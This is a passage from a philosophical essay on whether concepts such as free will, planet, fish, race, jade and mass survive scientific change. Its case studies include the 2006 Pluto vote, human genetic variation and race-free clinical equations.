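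Caruso (2015), in *Free will eliminativism*, accepts these assumptions but argues that both conventions lead to elimination. On the descriptive convention, "free will" fails to refer because nothing fits the description. On the causal-historical convention, we have to ask what people first applied the term to. They couldn't point at free will as they could point at a whale, so Caruso proposes that they named the feeling of choosing freely. He imagines people who respond to reasons as we do but feel no more in charge of their actions than someone whose hand moves a Ouija pointer. He thinks they would never have introduced the term. He also doubts that practices of blame and punishment could have fixed its reference, because they vary too much. Some honour cultures, for example, punish a man for what his relative did. If the feeling is the best candidate, and it presents our choices as undetermined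 when they are not, then "free will" has never referred to anything.

This argument has the same weakness as the story about Becher. The feeling is real, and so is whatever causes it. To conclude that the naming failed, Caruso has to say that people meant to name something undetermined. McCormick objects that this brings a description back into a theory that was supposed to do without one. McCormick adds that a failed first naming need not be final, because speakers can later attach the word to something else. "Madagascar", for example, once referred to part of the African mainland and now refers to the island.

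McCormick also objects to leaving both options open. Suppose a village healer is accused of witchcraft, and a scholar who admires her knowledge of herbs says that witches exist and that she is one. On the causal-historical convention he may be speaking the truth, but he could get her killed. He should drop the word, and he would lose little, because he can call her a healer. McCormick would keep the term "free will," however. Eliminativists want to prevent undeserved punishment, but a court that told a war criminal's victims that he was not responsible would add to the wrong he had done them, and McCormick gives the victims' claim more weight.

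That conclusion is less secure than the one about the healer. The court could tell the victims that the man knew what he was doing and did it on purpose, without using the term "free will". Dropping the term would not oblige anyone to release him either, because Caruso would still detain dangerous people, on the model of quarantine. If the term is kept but comes to mean only the ability to respond to reasons, people who hear that free will exists may still infer that criminals deserve to suffer, which the new meaning does not support. But people need a short way to distinguish a man who signs a contract willingly from one who signs at gunpoint, and if they dropped "free will" they would have to agree on a replacement.

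If no fact about reference settles whether to keep a word, the decision depends on considerations such as what people use it for, whether another word would do, and which false conclusions they are likely to keep drawing from it. The decision doesn't change the facts about the world. The healer has no supernatural powers whatever anyone calls her, and our choices are determined or they are not. But secure reference would then be a poor explanation of which concepts survived. We may say that "whale" referred all along and that "witch" never did partly because we kept one word and dropped the other.

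People can decide whether to keep the word "witch" by looking at its effects, including the women it helped to kill. It is harder to judge "harm" this way, because asking whether people would be worse off without the word already relies on much the same concept.

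## Planet, fish and other categories kept for human purposes

People who keep a word because it is useful may also draw its boundary where it is most useful. A green bean is a fruit to a botanist, who wants to explain how plants reproduce, but not to a cook. The two can agree on every fact about the bean. Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021), in *Moons Are Planets*, use this example and call the two classifications equally valid for their own purposes.

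A category like this is *interest-relative*, meaning that its boundary depends on human purposes as well as on the facts, but it isn't arbitrary. If something is a fruit in the botanist's sense, we can infer that it grew from a flower and probably contains seeds. "Animals first described on a Tuesday" is an arbitrary category, because if one of them has gills, we can't infer anything about the next. The facts determine which boundaries support useful inferences, and people choose among those boundaries according to what they want to do.

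Harm, wellbeing and fairness clearly serve purposes, but that may not guarantee that they would survive every scientific revolution. Planets and fish are good test cases, because people kept both words while arguing over what they cover.

### Pluto and the vote of 2006

For ancient Greek astronomers, a planet was any bright object that moved against the background of the stars. *How do you define a planet?* (Howells, 2026) points out that this included the Sun and the Moon but not the Earth. The clear cases of water stayed the same when chemists changed their theory of it, but after Copernicus "planet" lost the Sun and the Moon, two of its clearest cases, and gained the Earth. Astronomers later added Ceres, which they found between Mars and Jupiter in 1801, and removed it after finding dozens more bodies in the same region. They added Pluto in 1930. From the 1990s they found many other icy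 bodies beyond Neptune, including Eris in 2005, which is about as big as Pluto.

The International Astronomical Union (IAU) had one procedure for naming small bodies and none for naming a new planet, so its leaders thought they had to decide which Eris was. On 24 August 2006 its members voted for a definition with three conditions, which the IAU (2006) announced the same day. A planet

1. orbits the Sun;
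2. has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape;
3. has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto meets the first two conditions but fails the third because it moves through a belt of bodies on similar orbits and is too light to absorb or eject them.

Read strictly, the third condition would also exclude the Earth, since asteroids still cross its orbit. Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024), in *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, therefore ask whether a body is *able* to clear its surroundings within ten billion years, roughly the lifetime of the Sun. For a body that orbits the Sun, they calculate

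Π = 807 × m / a^(9/8),

where m is its mass in Earth masses and a is its average distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1. A body with a score above 1 is heavy enough to do the job. The last column of the table applies their formula to the same bodies at Pluto's distance.

| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Distance (Earth = 1) | Score | Score at Pluto's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 807 | 13 |
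| Mercury | 0.055 | 0.39 | 130 | 0.7 |
| Mars | 0.107 | 1.52 | 54 | 1.4 |
| Ceres | 0.00016 | 2.77 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Pluto | 0.0022 | 39.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Eris | 0.0028 | 68 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Mars has the lowest score of the eight planets, but its score is still more than a thousand times that of Ceres. The IAU's members voted for vague wording, but the line they drew is close to a wide natural gap.

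### What geologists want from the word

Alan Stern, who led the first space mission to Pluto, objects that the Earth would stop being a planet if someone moved it to the outer Solar System, which he calls crazy (Pearson, 2026, *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*). By Margot's formula, he is wrong about the Earth at Pluto's distance, where it would score 13 and still qualify. It would fail only beyond about 380 times its present distance from the Sun. But Mercury would fail at Pluto's distance, so he is right that identical bodies can be classified differently depending on where they orbit.

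Stern would call any body a planet if it is heavy enough to be round and too light to be a star. That gives the Solar System more than a hundred planets, including the Moon. A paper he co-wrote with Metzger explains why a geologist would want such a category. Mountains, volcanoes and buried oceans depend largely on a body's composition and size, and large moons have them too. After five years of reading old astronomical literature, Metzger and colleagues concluded that scientists classed moons as planets from the time of Copernicus until the 1920s, and that the idea of a small, orderly set of planets came from the public in the early 1800s. They argue that the IAU mistook a folk concept for a scientific one, and that a taxonomy should develop through research and never be decided by vote.

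Mike Brown, who led the team that discovered Eris, thinks the geologists' definition fails a simple test. In *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn’t a planet* (2026), he asks readers to look at the Moon and say whether it is a planet. Anyone who says no accepts that it matters what a body orbits, because the Moon is bigger than Pluto and once had active volcanoes. Brown also says that the wider definition goes against "500 years of common usage", but this is true only if common usage excludes how Metzger's astronomers used the word.

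Margot and colleagues tried to settle the matter impartially with computer programs that sort data into groups. Given the scores of the 18 heaviest bodies that orbit the Sun, the programs put the eight planets in one group and the rest in another. When the researchers sorted 35 bodies by the size of their orbits, the moons separated from the rest. They conclude that moons are distinct from planets, and add that Io would have no active volcanoes if it did not orbit Jupiter. But the researchers chose which measurements to use. They measured a moon's orbit around its planet and a planet's orbit around the Sun, so the moons were almost bound to form a separate group. A geologist who sorted the same bodies by internal structure might well group Titan, Saturn's largest moon, with Mars.

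They also offer a simpler definition based on mass. A planet would be anything that orbits a star, a brown dwarf (a body between a planet and a star) or the remnant of a star, and has a mass between 10²³ kilograms and 13 times that of Jupiter. Mercury has over three times the minimum mass, and Eris about a sixth of it. Astronomers can often estimate a distant world's mass, unlike its roundness. The two definitions can disagree. If the Moon orbited the Sun alone at the Earth's distance, it would score about 10 and pass the clearing test, but it would be too light for the definition by mass. Titan is heavy enough, and fails only because it orbits Saturn rather than a star.

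One could also give each purpose its own word. *Planetesimals To Brown Dwarfs*, published in the year of the vote, proposes "planemo" for any body in the right range of mass, whatever it orbits. The large moons would be planemos but not planets. The proposal is sensible, but it would not satisfy people who want Pluto to be called a planet.

The dispute continued in 2026. In April the head of NASA, Jared Isaacman, told a Senate hearing that he was in the camp of "make Pluto a planet again" and that the agency was preparing papers to reopen the discussion, as Wall (2026) reports in *NASA chief Jared Isaacman says he's fighting for Pluto*. NASA does not control the IAU, and in June Pearson found no sign that the IAU wanted to revisit the question. Margot and Gladman had submitted a revised definition to the IAU before its 2024 General Assembly, without success, and expected no action before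 the next assembly in 2027. Pluto was still a dwarf planet on the twentieth anniversary of the vote. The planetary astronomer Paul Byrne told Cooper (2026), in *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status*, that "Nature doesn't care what we call Pluto," though he would call it a planet himself.

Nearly everyone in the dispute over whether Pluto is a planet agrees about its mass, orbit and mountains, but they disagree about which of these properties should define a planet. The choice depends on whether one wants to explain how planetary systems form or how individual worlds work.

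### Whales, bumblebees and the law

A complete branch of the evolutionary tree consists of an ancestor and all its descendants, and fish do not form one. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, because the salmon's lineage split off before those of the lungfish and the cow separated. Any complete branch that contains both salmon and lungfish therefore also contains cows and humans. Biologists can still use "fish" for the animals on that branch that never developed limbs, but that group leaves out some of the ancestor's descendants.

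In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whales were fish. To protect buyers from contaminated oil, state law required an inspector to check all fish oil on sale and set a penalty of 25 dollars a barrel. Samuel Judd had bought three uninspected barrels of whale oil, and the inspector, James Maurice, sued him. *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, by the Historical Society of the New York Courts, describes the evidence on both sides. Maurice's lawyers showed that people commonly took "fish oil" to include whale oil. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified for Judd that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". He meant that neither is a fish, but his comparison also holds if animals are classified by complete branches of the evolutionary tree, because whales and humans both belong to the branch that contains all the fish.

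The jury took fifteen minutes to find for the inspector. Burnett (2009), a historian of the trial, describes four groups with a claim to know about whales: ordinary New Yorkers, naturalists, whalemen, and the merchants who traded in oil. He thinks each had a plausible account of what whales were, suited to its own work. The jury did not clearly make a mistake about whales, since a buyer could be cheated with bad whale oil as easily as with bad cod oil, whatever the anatomy of whales. The legislature soon limited inspection to fish liver oil. The judge took this as a sign that the old law had covered whale oil and refused a new trial.

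California lawmakers have stretched the word "fish" much further. The state's Endangered Species Act protects birds, mammals, fish, amphibians, reptiles and plants, but does not mention insects (Lee, 2022, *Farm groups 'troubled' by court's bumblebee ruling*). However, the state's legal definition of "fish" has included invertebrates since 1969, according to Mondaq's *Sound Fishy?*. In 2019 officials used that definition to make four kinds of bumblebee candidates for protection. Farm groups sued and won, but an appeal court reversed the decision in May 2022. The judges accepted that a fish "as the term is commonly understood" lives in water (The Washington Times, 2022), but held that the legal definition also covers animals on land, noting that the state already protected a land snail.

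The New York jurors were applying a concept they used every day, which oil traders had practical reasons to draw broadly, whereas the California judges were applying a written definition that legislators could have attached to any other word. Nobody who read the California ruling would expect a bumblebee to have the features of a fish. The ruling shows how far people can extend a label when they say openly what they are doing, but it is weak evidence about the everyday concept of a fish.

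### Several true classifications

The British philosopher John Dupré thinks the jurors and the naturalists could both have been right. In *The Disorder of Things* (1993) he defends *promiscuous realism*. Living things resemble one another in countless ways, all of them real, and people with different interests have reason to name different resemblances. Biologists may group organisms by ancestry, and cooks by taste. Dupré denies that any one grouping is the true one and the rest are mistakes. In a later essay, *Are Whales Fish?* (1999), he accepts that whales are mammals but doubts that this shows they are not fish.

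This view still rules out many classifications, because a classification has to follow resemblances that exist. Dupré can therefore say that nothing contains phlogiston. The main objection is that some classifications support far more inferences than others. Someone who learns that whales are mammals can infer that they have lungs, warm blood and milk, and much else that nobody has yet thought to check. Even whalers needed to know that whales breathe air, because they found them by watching for them to surface. Dupré can answer that inferences are valuable only to people who want to draw them. That is true, but few people know in advance which inferences they will want, so they have a reason to prefer categories that support more of them.

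Joseph LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) argues that when scientists change the boundary of a category such as "fish", they are often giving a vague word a more precise meaning. Scientists discover how animals are related, and then decide how to use the old word. On this view, earlier speakers who called whales fish said nothing false, because their use of the word had not settled whether it applied to whales. On the causal-historical theory of reference, by contrast, "fish" had a definite extension all along, and biologists discovered that whales were outside it.

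Pluto fits this account unusually well because astronomers decided its status by a vote. Astronomers in 1930 had no rule about clearing orbits, and would have been equally entitled to adopt Stern's definition or the IAU's. The choice was still constrained, because a definition that included Pluto but excluded Eris would have needed a relevant difference between them, and nobody had found one. If LaPorte is right, people who learn more about the world might notice distinctions they had never drawn and have to decide which of them to use in defining "harm", rather than discover what the word had meant all along.

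### Whether a boundary can be wrong

The essayist Scott Alexander goes further in *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014). He defends an ancient king who counts whales as fish because the people who hunt them need boats. He compares categories to the borders between countries, which people draw partly along rivers and partly for peace and convenience, and writes that borders "are not objectively true or false". He applies this mainly to transgender people, arguing that we may classify people as men or women by how they identify, since this spares some of them great distress and requires no false belief about anyone's body.

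Zack Davis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, disputes this kind of reasoning in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019). He treats categories as tools for prediction. When a friend says there is a fish in the bucket, we expect gills and scales without looking. A boundary that groups unlike things together makes such predictions worse, and in that sense it can be a bad one whatever people feel about it. Davis accepts that our interests affect which predictions we care about, but he objects to choosing a boundary for the effects of *saying* the word. In one of his examples, a speaker might deny that a pill is poison because they expect it to be safe to swallow, or because the manufacturer would sue them for calling it poison. In the second case the speaker has changed the word's boundary to protect themselves, and a listener who relies on it could die.

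Alexander and Davis would both let a king group whales with cod for fishing purposes, and neither thinks the grouping changes whales' anatomy. They disagree about whether comfort, safety or legal convenience may count as reasons for moving a boundary. Davis's example shows that moving a boundary for such reasons is dangerous when listeners keep drawing the old inferences. The example is less persuasive when everyone knows about the change, as with the California bees. In Alexander's own case, much depends on what listeners infer from "man" and "woman" in a given conversation, and people disagree about that.

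Davis's distinction is harder to apply to categories that people would never draw without certain values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, discusses these in *Unnatural Categories* (2008). Cyanide stops cells using oxygen, while the toxin that causes botulism paralyses muscles. A chemist who did not care whether anything lived would have little reason to group them. We call both poisons because we want to stay alive. Given that aim, toxicologists can find out by ordinary research what is poisonous, and they can be wrong about it.

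With other categories of this kind, we may have to consult our values again for each new case. Suppose a drug removed all grief within an hour of a death. Even if doctors knew all its effects on the brain and on later behaviour, people might still disagree about whether it harmed a widow who took it. "Harm" seems to work like "poison" when the question is about lead or broken legs, and like this second kind of category when the question is about grief. We could therefore keep the concept even if our ontology had no natural class of harmful things, just as we keep "poison" although chemistry has no natural class of poisons. But a richer world might contain many more cases like the drug, in which the old concept doesn't determine whether someone has been harmed.

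### How much safety a purpose gives

People may drop a concept once it no longer serves their purposes. For centuries English law used the concept of an illegitimate child to decide who could inherit. Acts of Parliament in 1969 and 1987 removed most of the legal difference between children of married and unmarried parents, and the word is now rare in ordinary speech. People still knew that some children had unmarried parents, but they no longer wanted to treat those children differently, and many came to think it had been cruel to do so. A category may also serve a harmful purpose, as with the racial categories that people used to defend slavery.

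A better concept may also replace an old one while the purpose stays the same, as oxygen replaced phlogiston in explanations of burning. This is hard to use as a criterion because people usually judge which concept was better after one has replaced the other, and even then they may disagree, as Chang and Kitcher do about oxygen. To predict anything about harm or fairness, we would have to say beforehand what the concept is for and how another could serve that purpose better.

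A concept can be useful even if it refers to nothing. The concept of a witch, for example, is useful where fear of witches keeps neighbours civil. The concepts of planet and poison are useful because people who apply them get facts about the world right. Anyone who argues that the concept of harm will survive scientific revolutions because it is useful needs to show that it is useful in the same way as planet and poison.

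The concept of harm serves a purpose that seems unusually likely to last. As long as people can be hurt and others can prevent it, they will need some way to say what to prevent. Partial replacements already exist. Health economists compare treatments by *quality-adjusted life years*, in which a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health counts as less, so four extra years at a quality of 0.5 count as much as two in full health. A health service can use these numbers to divide its budget without mentioning harm. But economists get the weights largely by asking people how bad it would be to live with a given pain or disability, and people answer using much the same concept that the numbers were meant to replace.

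## Race after population genetics

Race is closer to a value concept than planet or fish is, because people have long used it to rank one another. In 1758 Carl Linnaeus, who founded the modern system of naming species, sorted humanity into four main varieties and wrote that Europeans were governed by laws and Africans by caprice. *Polygenic risk, population structure and ongoing difficulties with race in human genetics* cites historical research showing that people used the modern concept of race from the start to justify colonialism, slavery and genocide. The philosopher K. Anthony Appiah calls the theory behind such claims *racialism*. It holds that humanity divides into a few groups whose members share inherited physical, moral and intellectual traits that members of other groups lack.

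Geneticists have since learned a great deal about how people differ. The historical argument is about how people decide what to do with an old concept that carries judgements of worth once they have a much richer science, and race now comes unusually close to that situation. Hardly any scholar still defends racialism, but scholars still disagree about whether races exist.

### How genetic variation is divided

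In 1972, the American geneticist Richard Lewontin made the best-known calculation of how human genetic variation is divided within and between races. He used published data on 17 *loci*, places in the genome where people carry different versions of a gene, and grouped the world's populations into seven races. On average, 85.4 per cent of the variation at a locus was among individuals within a single population, 8.3 per cent was between populations of the same race, and 6.3 per cent was between races.

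Novembre (2022), in *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity*, explains the last figure in terms of information. With the shortest possible code, a message reporting which version of a gene a person carries could be 6.3 per cent shorter on average if the receiver already knew the person's race.

Later researchers found much the same pattern with far more data. In *Genetic structure of human populations* (2002), Noah Rosenberg and colleagues studied 377 loci in 1,056 people from 52 populations and found 93 to 95 per cent of the variation within populations and 3 to 5 per cent between major groups. In *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program* (2025), Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues analysed about two million variants in 230,016 Americans and found 93.4 per cent of the variation within the country's racial and ethnic categories.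 Estimates of the share between races vary more than estimates of the share within populations. One study from the 1990s estimated the share between races at about 12 per cent, twice Lewontin's figure, and Lewontin said the answer depended on "how you decide who goes in what race".

Skin colour gives a misleading impression of the rest of the genome. Novembre cites an estimate that 91 per cent of the variation in skin colour lies *between* populations. Populations differ less at a typical locus, because they have not been apart long enough to diverge much and migration has kept mixing them.

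The most direct evidence against racial essences comes from complete genomes. Anders Bergström and colleagues sequenced 929 people from 54 populations for *Insights into human genetic variation and population history from 929 diverse genomes* (2020). They found no variant carried by everyone in one major region and by nobody elsewhere. Lewontin concluded in 1972 that racial classification had "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance" and that nobody could justify continuing it.

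### How a hundred weak clues add up

In *Human genetic diversity* (2003), the British statistician and geneticist Edwards accepted Lewontin's figures but not his conclusion. He showed with a simple example that populations can differ only slightly at every locus and still be easy to tell apart.

Take a gene with two versions, plus and minus. To keep the sums simple, suppose that each person carries one copy. In population A, 30 per cent of people carry the plus version, and in population B, 70 per cent do. If we score plus as 1 and minus as 0, the variance in a group where a fraction p carries plus is p(1 − p). Within each population this is

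0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

If the populations are the same size, half of all the people carry plus, so the total variance is

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The share within populations is therefore 0.21/0.25, or 84 per cent, which is close to Lewontin's figure. One person's version of this gene is weak evidence of where they come from. If we guess B for everyone with plus and A for everyone with minus, we misclassify 30 per cent of people.

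Suppose we look at 100 loci like this one, and that within each population, knowing a person's version at one locus doesn't help us guess their version at another. People from A carry 30 pluses on average and people from B carry 70. The standard deviation, which measures how far people typically fall from their group's average, is √(100 × 0.21), or about 4.6, in both populations. If we guess B for anyone with more than 50 pluses and A for everyone else, we will be wrong only about people who are more than four standard deviations from their group's average.

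| Loci used | Variation within populations at each locus | People misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 30% |
| 3 | 84% | 22% |
| 20 | 84% | 3% |
| 100 | 84% | about 1 in 64,000 |

Anyone who looks at one locus at a time misses the correlations between loci. In the two populations combined, a person with plus at one locus is more likely to have plus at another, because plus is more common in B at both loci. Edwards argued that these correlations contain most of the information about where people come from.

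With the same numbers, two people from A still have different versions at 42 of the 100 loci on average, while a person from A and a person from B differ at 58. In a study of real genetic data that Novembre describes, a pair from different populations was more alike than a pair from the same population about 20 per cent of the time when compared at 100 loci, and never when compared at many thousands.

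Rosenberg and colleagues had already shown that this kind of sorting works in practice. They identified six genetic clusters without using information about where people came from. Five clusters matched major regions of the world, and the sixth was mainly the Kalash, a small group in the mountains of Pakistan.

Lewontin and Edwards were largely answering different questions. Lewontin asked how much we can learn about a typical gene from someone's racial label, and the answer is very little. Edwards asked whether we can infer where someone's ancestors lived by looking at many genes together, and we can. Novembre points out that Lewontin never denied that people could be classified by ancestry. Lewontin himself wrote that nobody would mistake a Finn for an Aboriginal Australian.

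### Why neither finding settles whether races exist

We can't conclude from Lewontin's figures that there are no races unless we know how much variation must lie between groups for them to count as races. A zoology textbook he co-wrote in 1960 suggests one standard. It describes fruit flies from three places in western North America whose number of bristles varied about four times as much between places as between individuals, and concludes that the flies formed distinct geographical races. Humans fall far short of this standard at a typical locus. But the textbook used a single bodily trait, and humans would meet the standard if we used skin colour alone.

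To conclude from Edwards's example that races exist, we would have to count every group we can identify from its genes as a race. In 1976 two researchers used several loci to assign Yanomama people in the Amazon to their home villages with better accuracy than chance. Geneticists can now detect subtle differences between populations within Europe. With enough loci they can distinguish almost any two groups whose members have mostly had children among themselves, but nobody thinks each Amazonian village is a separate race.

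The clusters also look less distinct in a large sample of Americans. Some earlier analyses had used UMAP, a method that compresses genetic data into a flat picture and can exaggerate the gaps between groups. Gouveia and colleagues used older methods that distort distances less, and found gradients rather than separate clusters. Participants who identified as Black had 83 per cent African ancestry on average, with averages of 86 per cent in South Carolina and 77 per cent in California. About one in a hundred of them had mostly European ancestry. This is consistent with the "one-drop rule" that many Americans long followed, under which a single Black ancestor made a person Black.

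Neither Lewontin nor Edwards tested claims about intelligence or character. Novembre reports that many population geneticists expect any inherited differences in behaviour between populations to be negligible, while others think some differences probably exist. Lewontin thought there was no reason to believe in racially distinctive genes for IQ, but admitted in 2003 that he had not proved there were none. Edwards warned against basing moral equality on biological similarity, because any difference discovered later would then become an argument for inequality.

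### What philosophers take races to be

Appiah and Naomi Zack conclude that there are no races. Mallon (2006), in *‘Race’*, reconstructs their case using the two main theories of reference. On the descriptive theory, "race" refers to nothing, because nothing fits the racialist description. On the causal-historical theory, the best candidate might be populations that rarely have children with outsiders. But this would pick out the wrong groups, since the Amish or Irish Protestants might count as races while Black Americans would not. Appiah adds that such populations would explain little about social life, which people expect race to explain. He still accepts that racial *identities* are real, since being labelled Black or white affects how people live.

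Other philosophers think races are, or once were, biological populations. Robin Andreasen identifies them with complete branches of the human family tree. She thinks such branches existed in the past but that intermarriage has been dissolving them. Philip Kitcher requires only that groups living in the same area rarely have children together, and he cites low rates of marriage between Black and white Americans as evidence that these groups may still meet that condition. On his account, people who choose partners by an arbitrary social label could eventually turn the label into a biological division.

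Quayshawn Spencer has argued that "race", as American officials use it, refers to five continental populations, which match the five regional clusters found by Rosenberg and colleagues. This gives the word something biologically real to refer to without assuming racial essences. However, the clusters put people from Pakistan with Europeans, whereas American census forms class them as Asian. Spencer could answer that a word can refer to something even if people apply it wrongly to some cases, but South Asia has about two billion people, so this would be a large error. The government also changed the official list in 2024, adding a "Middle Eastern or North African" category and putting "Hispanic or Latino" alongside the racial ones, though no genetic discovery had prompted the change.

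Constructionists hold that races exist because societies create them. Michael Root says there were no races in ancient Athens, because the Athenians did not divide people by race. Sally Haslanger defines a racial group as one that a society treats as superior or inferior because of bodily features that people take as signs of ancestry in a particular region. On her definition, races would disappear if the hierarchy did, even if people's looks and ancestry stayed the same. To many this sounds like a change of subject. Haslanger can accept that, because she is asking which concept of race would be most useful in opposing injustice, not what people already mean by the word.

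Glasgow (2006), in *A Third Way in the Race Debate*, argues that Appiah and his constructionist critics both oversimplify what people mean by "race". Appiah treats it as a biological term, while Paul Taylor, who defends the reality of races, treats it as a social one. Both appeal to how past experts used the word, but Appiah cites writers such as Thomas Jefferson and Taylor cites W. E. B. Du Bois. Glasgow concludes that the experts collectively used it in both senses, and that ordinary speakers still define race partly by bodily features such as skin colour, so a purely social concept of race would be new.

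Glasgow also rejects the inference from "race is an illusion" to "we should stop talking about race". If we have good moral or political reasons to keep racial language, we can reconstruct it so that "race" refers to something real. But people might still hear the old meaning, as they might with "free will".

### Whether they disagree about anything but the word

Mallon argues that most of this dispute is about language. All sides agree that there are no racial essences, that people classify one another by looks and ancestry, and that this classification has done great harm and affects whom people marry. Even the biological claims are compatible, because Appiah and Zack can accept that partly isolated populations once existed and still refuse to call them races.

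He illustrates this with compensation for civil rights violations. Someone who denies that races exist can say that the United States owes compensation to "those persons who have been classified as 'black'", while a constructionist can say that the debt is to Black people, but both would send the money to the same households.

Mallon thinks philosophers make the dispute over race look like one about what exists by each assuming a different theory of reference. He doubts that they will ever agree on the correct theory, and he does not think agreement would settle whether to keep using racial language. We should give up that language if it were deeply oppressive, even if it referred to something, and keep it if it were indispensable for correcting injustice, even if it referred to nothing. He would decide by looking at its effects, such as whether it encourages racism and whether people value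 the communities they have formed around it.

The effects of a word depend on what people take it to mean. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that his race raises his risk of heart disease. If she means that discrimination has damaged his health and he thinks she is talking about his genes, he may conclude that nothing can be done. Mallon can count this misunderstanding as a drawback of using the word, but then we have to find out what "race" means to the people who hear it, which is part of the inquiry into meaning that he wanted to set aside.

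The agreement may also be narrower than he suggests. He describes philosophers who had all rejected racialism. In a footnote he concedes that this rejection may be too weak, because a group could lack an essence and still differ on average from other groups in inherited behaviour. Geneticists disagree about such differences, and more data could show that one side is wrong. They have also disagreed about how much clusters like those of Rosenberg and colleagues depend on which populations researchers sample, which is a question about people's genes rather than the word "race".

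Mallon's argument works better for the dispute between Appiah and the constructionists, because both sides would describe almost any particular case of discrimination in the same way. Their dispute resembles the one over whether Pluto is a planet, except that a person may lose a job or a place in a queue because they are classified as Black.

### What doctors and governments did

In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, told geneticists not to use race as a proxy for genetic variation. It advised them to choose descriptions that suit each study's purpose and to explain their choice. It still considered racial categories useful in some research on unequal health, where scientists may study how racism affects the body.

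Doctors were meanwhile removing race from some of their formulas. They use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. In earlier studies, Black participants had somewhat higher creatinine than others with the same kidney function, so a widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. This could delay a transplant, because American patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time only when their estimated function falls to 20 or below. A non-Black patient with a result of 18 qualified, but the laboratory multiplied a Black patient's 18 by 1.159 and reported 20.9, which was too high to qualify.

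In 2021 two American kidney associations recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function that left out race. James Diao and colleagues projected that using it would give about 434,000 Black adults a new diagnosis of chronic kidney disease and remove the diagnosis from about 5.5 million non-Black adults. The equation's developers found that, compared with direct measurements, it slightly underestimated kidney function in Black people and slightly overestimated it in everyone else. Adding a second blood test, for the protein cystatin C, reduced these errors. The racial adjustment had partly compensated for the limits of the creatinine test.

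Lung specialists similarly moved to an equation without race in 2023. Their older equations predicted smaller lungs for Black people, so a Black patient with damaged lungs could count as healthy. In 2024, Diao and colleagues estimated that removing race would change whether 12.5 million Americans counted as having impaired breathing. The new equation predicted symptoms and deaths about as well as the old one. Many Black veterans would become eligible for larger disability payments, but some Black applicants would fail the breathing tests for jobs such as firefighting.

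The nature of race has also become a matter of US federal policy. In a March 2025 order on the Smithsonian museums, President Donald Trump criticised an exhibition of American sculpture for promoting the view that race is "not a biological reality but a social construct". The order did not define race, so it is unclear which biological facts he was defending. Kitcher and Andreasen could accept that races have a biological reality and still reject Linnaeus's claim that Europeans are governed by laws and Africans by caprice.

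### What people still use the word for

Scholars have largely given up the belief in racial essences and the ranking it supported, but many keep the word "race" to describe discrimination and remedy it. The kidney equation shows why they might need it. From 2023, American transplant centres had to find Black patients whose waiting time had started late because of the old formula and credit them with the lost time. By the spring of 2024, more than 14,000 people had gained an average of about two years of waiting time. The centres could stop using race to calculate kidney function, but to repair the damage they had to know which patients the laboratories had treated as Black.

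Appiah could describe these patients as people whom others had classified as Black, so the remedy requires a record of that classification but not a belief in races. In 2003 California voters rejected a proposal to stop public agencies from classifying people by race. Glasgow notes that popular support for eliminating racial categories came largely from people who wanted to make policies such as affirmative action impossible.

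Genetics did much to discredit racial essences, but people had to judge that the old formula had treated the patients unfairly before they could conclude that anyone was owed two years of waiting time.

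## One concept that turns out to be several, and the case of fairness

Part of the trouble with "race" was that people used one word for partly isolated populations, social labels and inherited essences. When a concept splits like this, people can keep using the old word for all of them, reserve it for one of them, or replace it with several new words. Splitting differs from elimination because at least some of the things exist, and from keeping a concept because people may have to decide which of them they meant or wanted.

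### Jade and mass

Chinese carvers worked jade for thousands of years, and nearly all of it was nephrite, a silicate of calcium and magnesium. In the eighteenth century large amounts of a similar stone began to arrive from Burma, and people came to call it jade too. In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that the Burmese stone was a different mineral, a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and named it jadeite.

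A jeweller can truthfully call either stone jade, but general claims about jade became less reliable. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim pointed out that someone who tests many pieces of jade may have tested only jadeite, and would then have learned nothing about nephrite. Jadeite is about 3.3 times as dense as water and nephrite about 3.0 times, so measuring the density of one would give the wrong figure for the other. Mineralogists use the two narrower words, while shops still sell "jade". A customer who wanted jade now has to decide which kind, and the finest jadeite costs far more than nephrite.

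Newton's concept of mass split in a less obvious way. In his theory a body's mass is the same for every observer, and its momentum is its mass times its velocity. No single quantity in special relativity has both features. A body's *proper mass*, m, is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by the velocity does not give the momentum. For that one needs the *relativistic mass*

M = m / √(1 − v²/c²),

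where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. M depends on how fast the body is moving relative to the observer. At 60 per cent of the speed of light it is 1.25 times m, but for an airliner in flight the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newton had no reason to distinguish them.

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the American philosopher Hartry Field asked whether Newton's word "mass" referred to relativistic mass or rest mass. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answered that no fact settles the matter and that the word referred "partially" to both. On this view, a Newtonian statement is true if it is true of both quantities and false if it is false of both. "The sun has more mass than the earth" is therefore true, but "momentum is mass times velocity" is neither true nor false, because it holds only for relativistic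 mass.

According to Norton's *Meaning spaces*, Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, thought the break was more complete, much as the Churchlands did. John Earman and Arthur Fine argued the opposite, that "mass" had always meant proper mass, as it does for most physicists today. But physicists could have adopted that usage whether or not Newton meant proper mass.

These cases are evidence against the idea that concepts survive because they refer to a single thing. Jade and mass each turned out to be more than one thing, but people kept both words. After Joseph Black distinguished heat from temperature, no one denied that either existed.

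### Emotion, concept and pain

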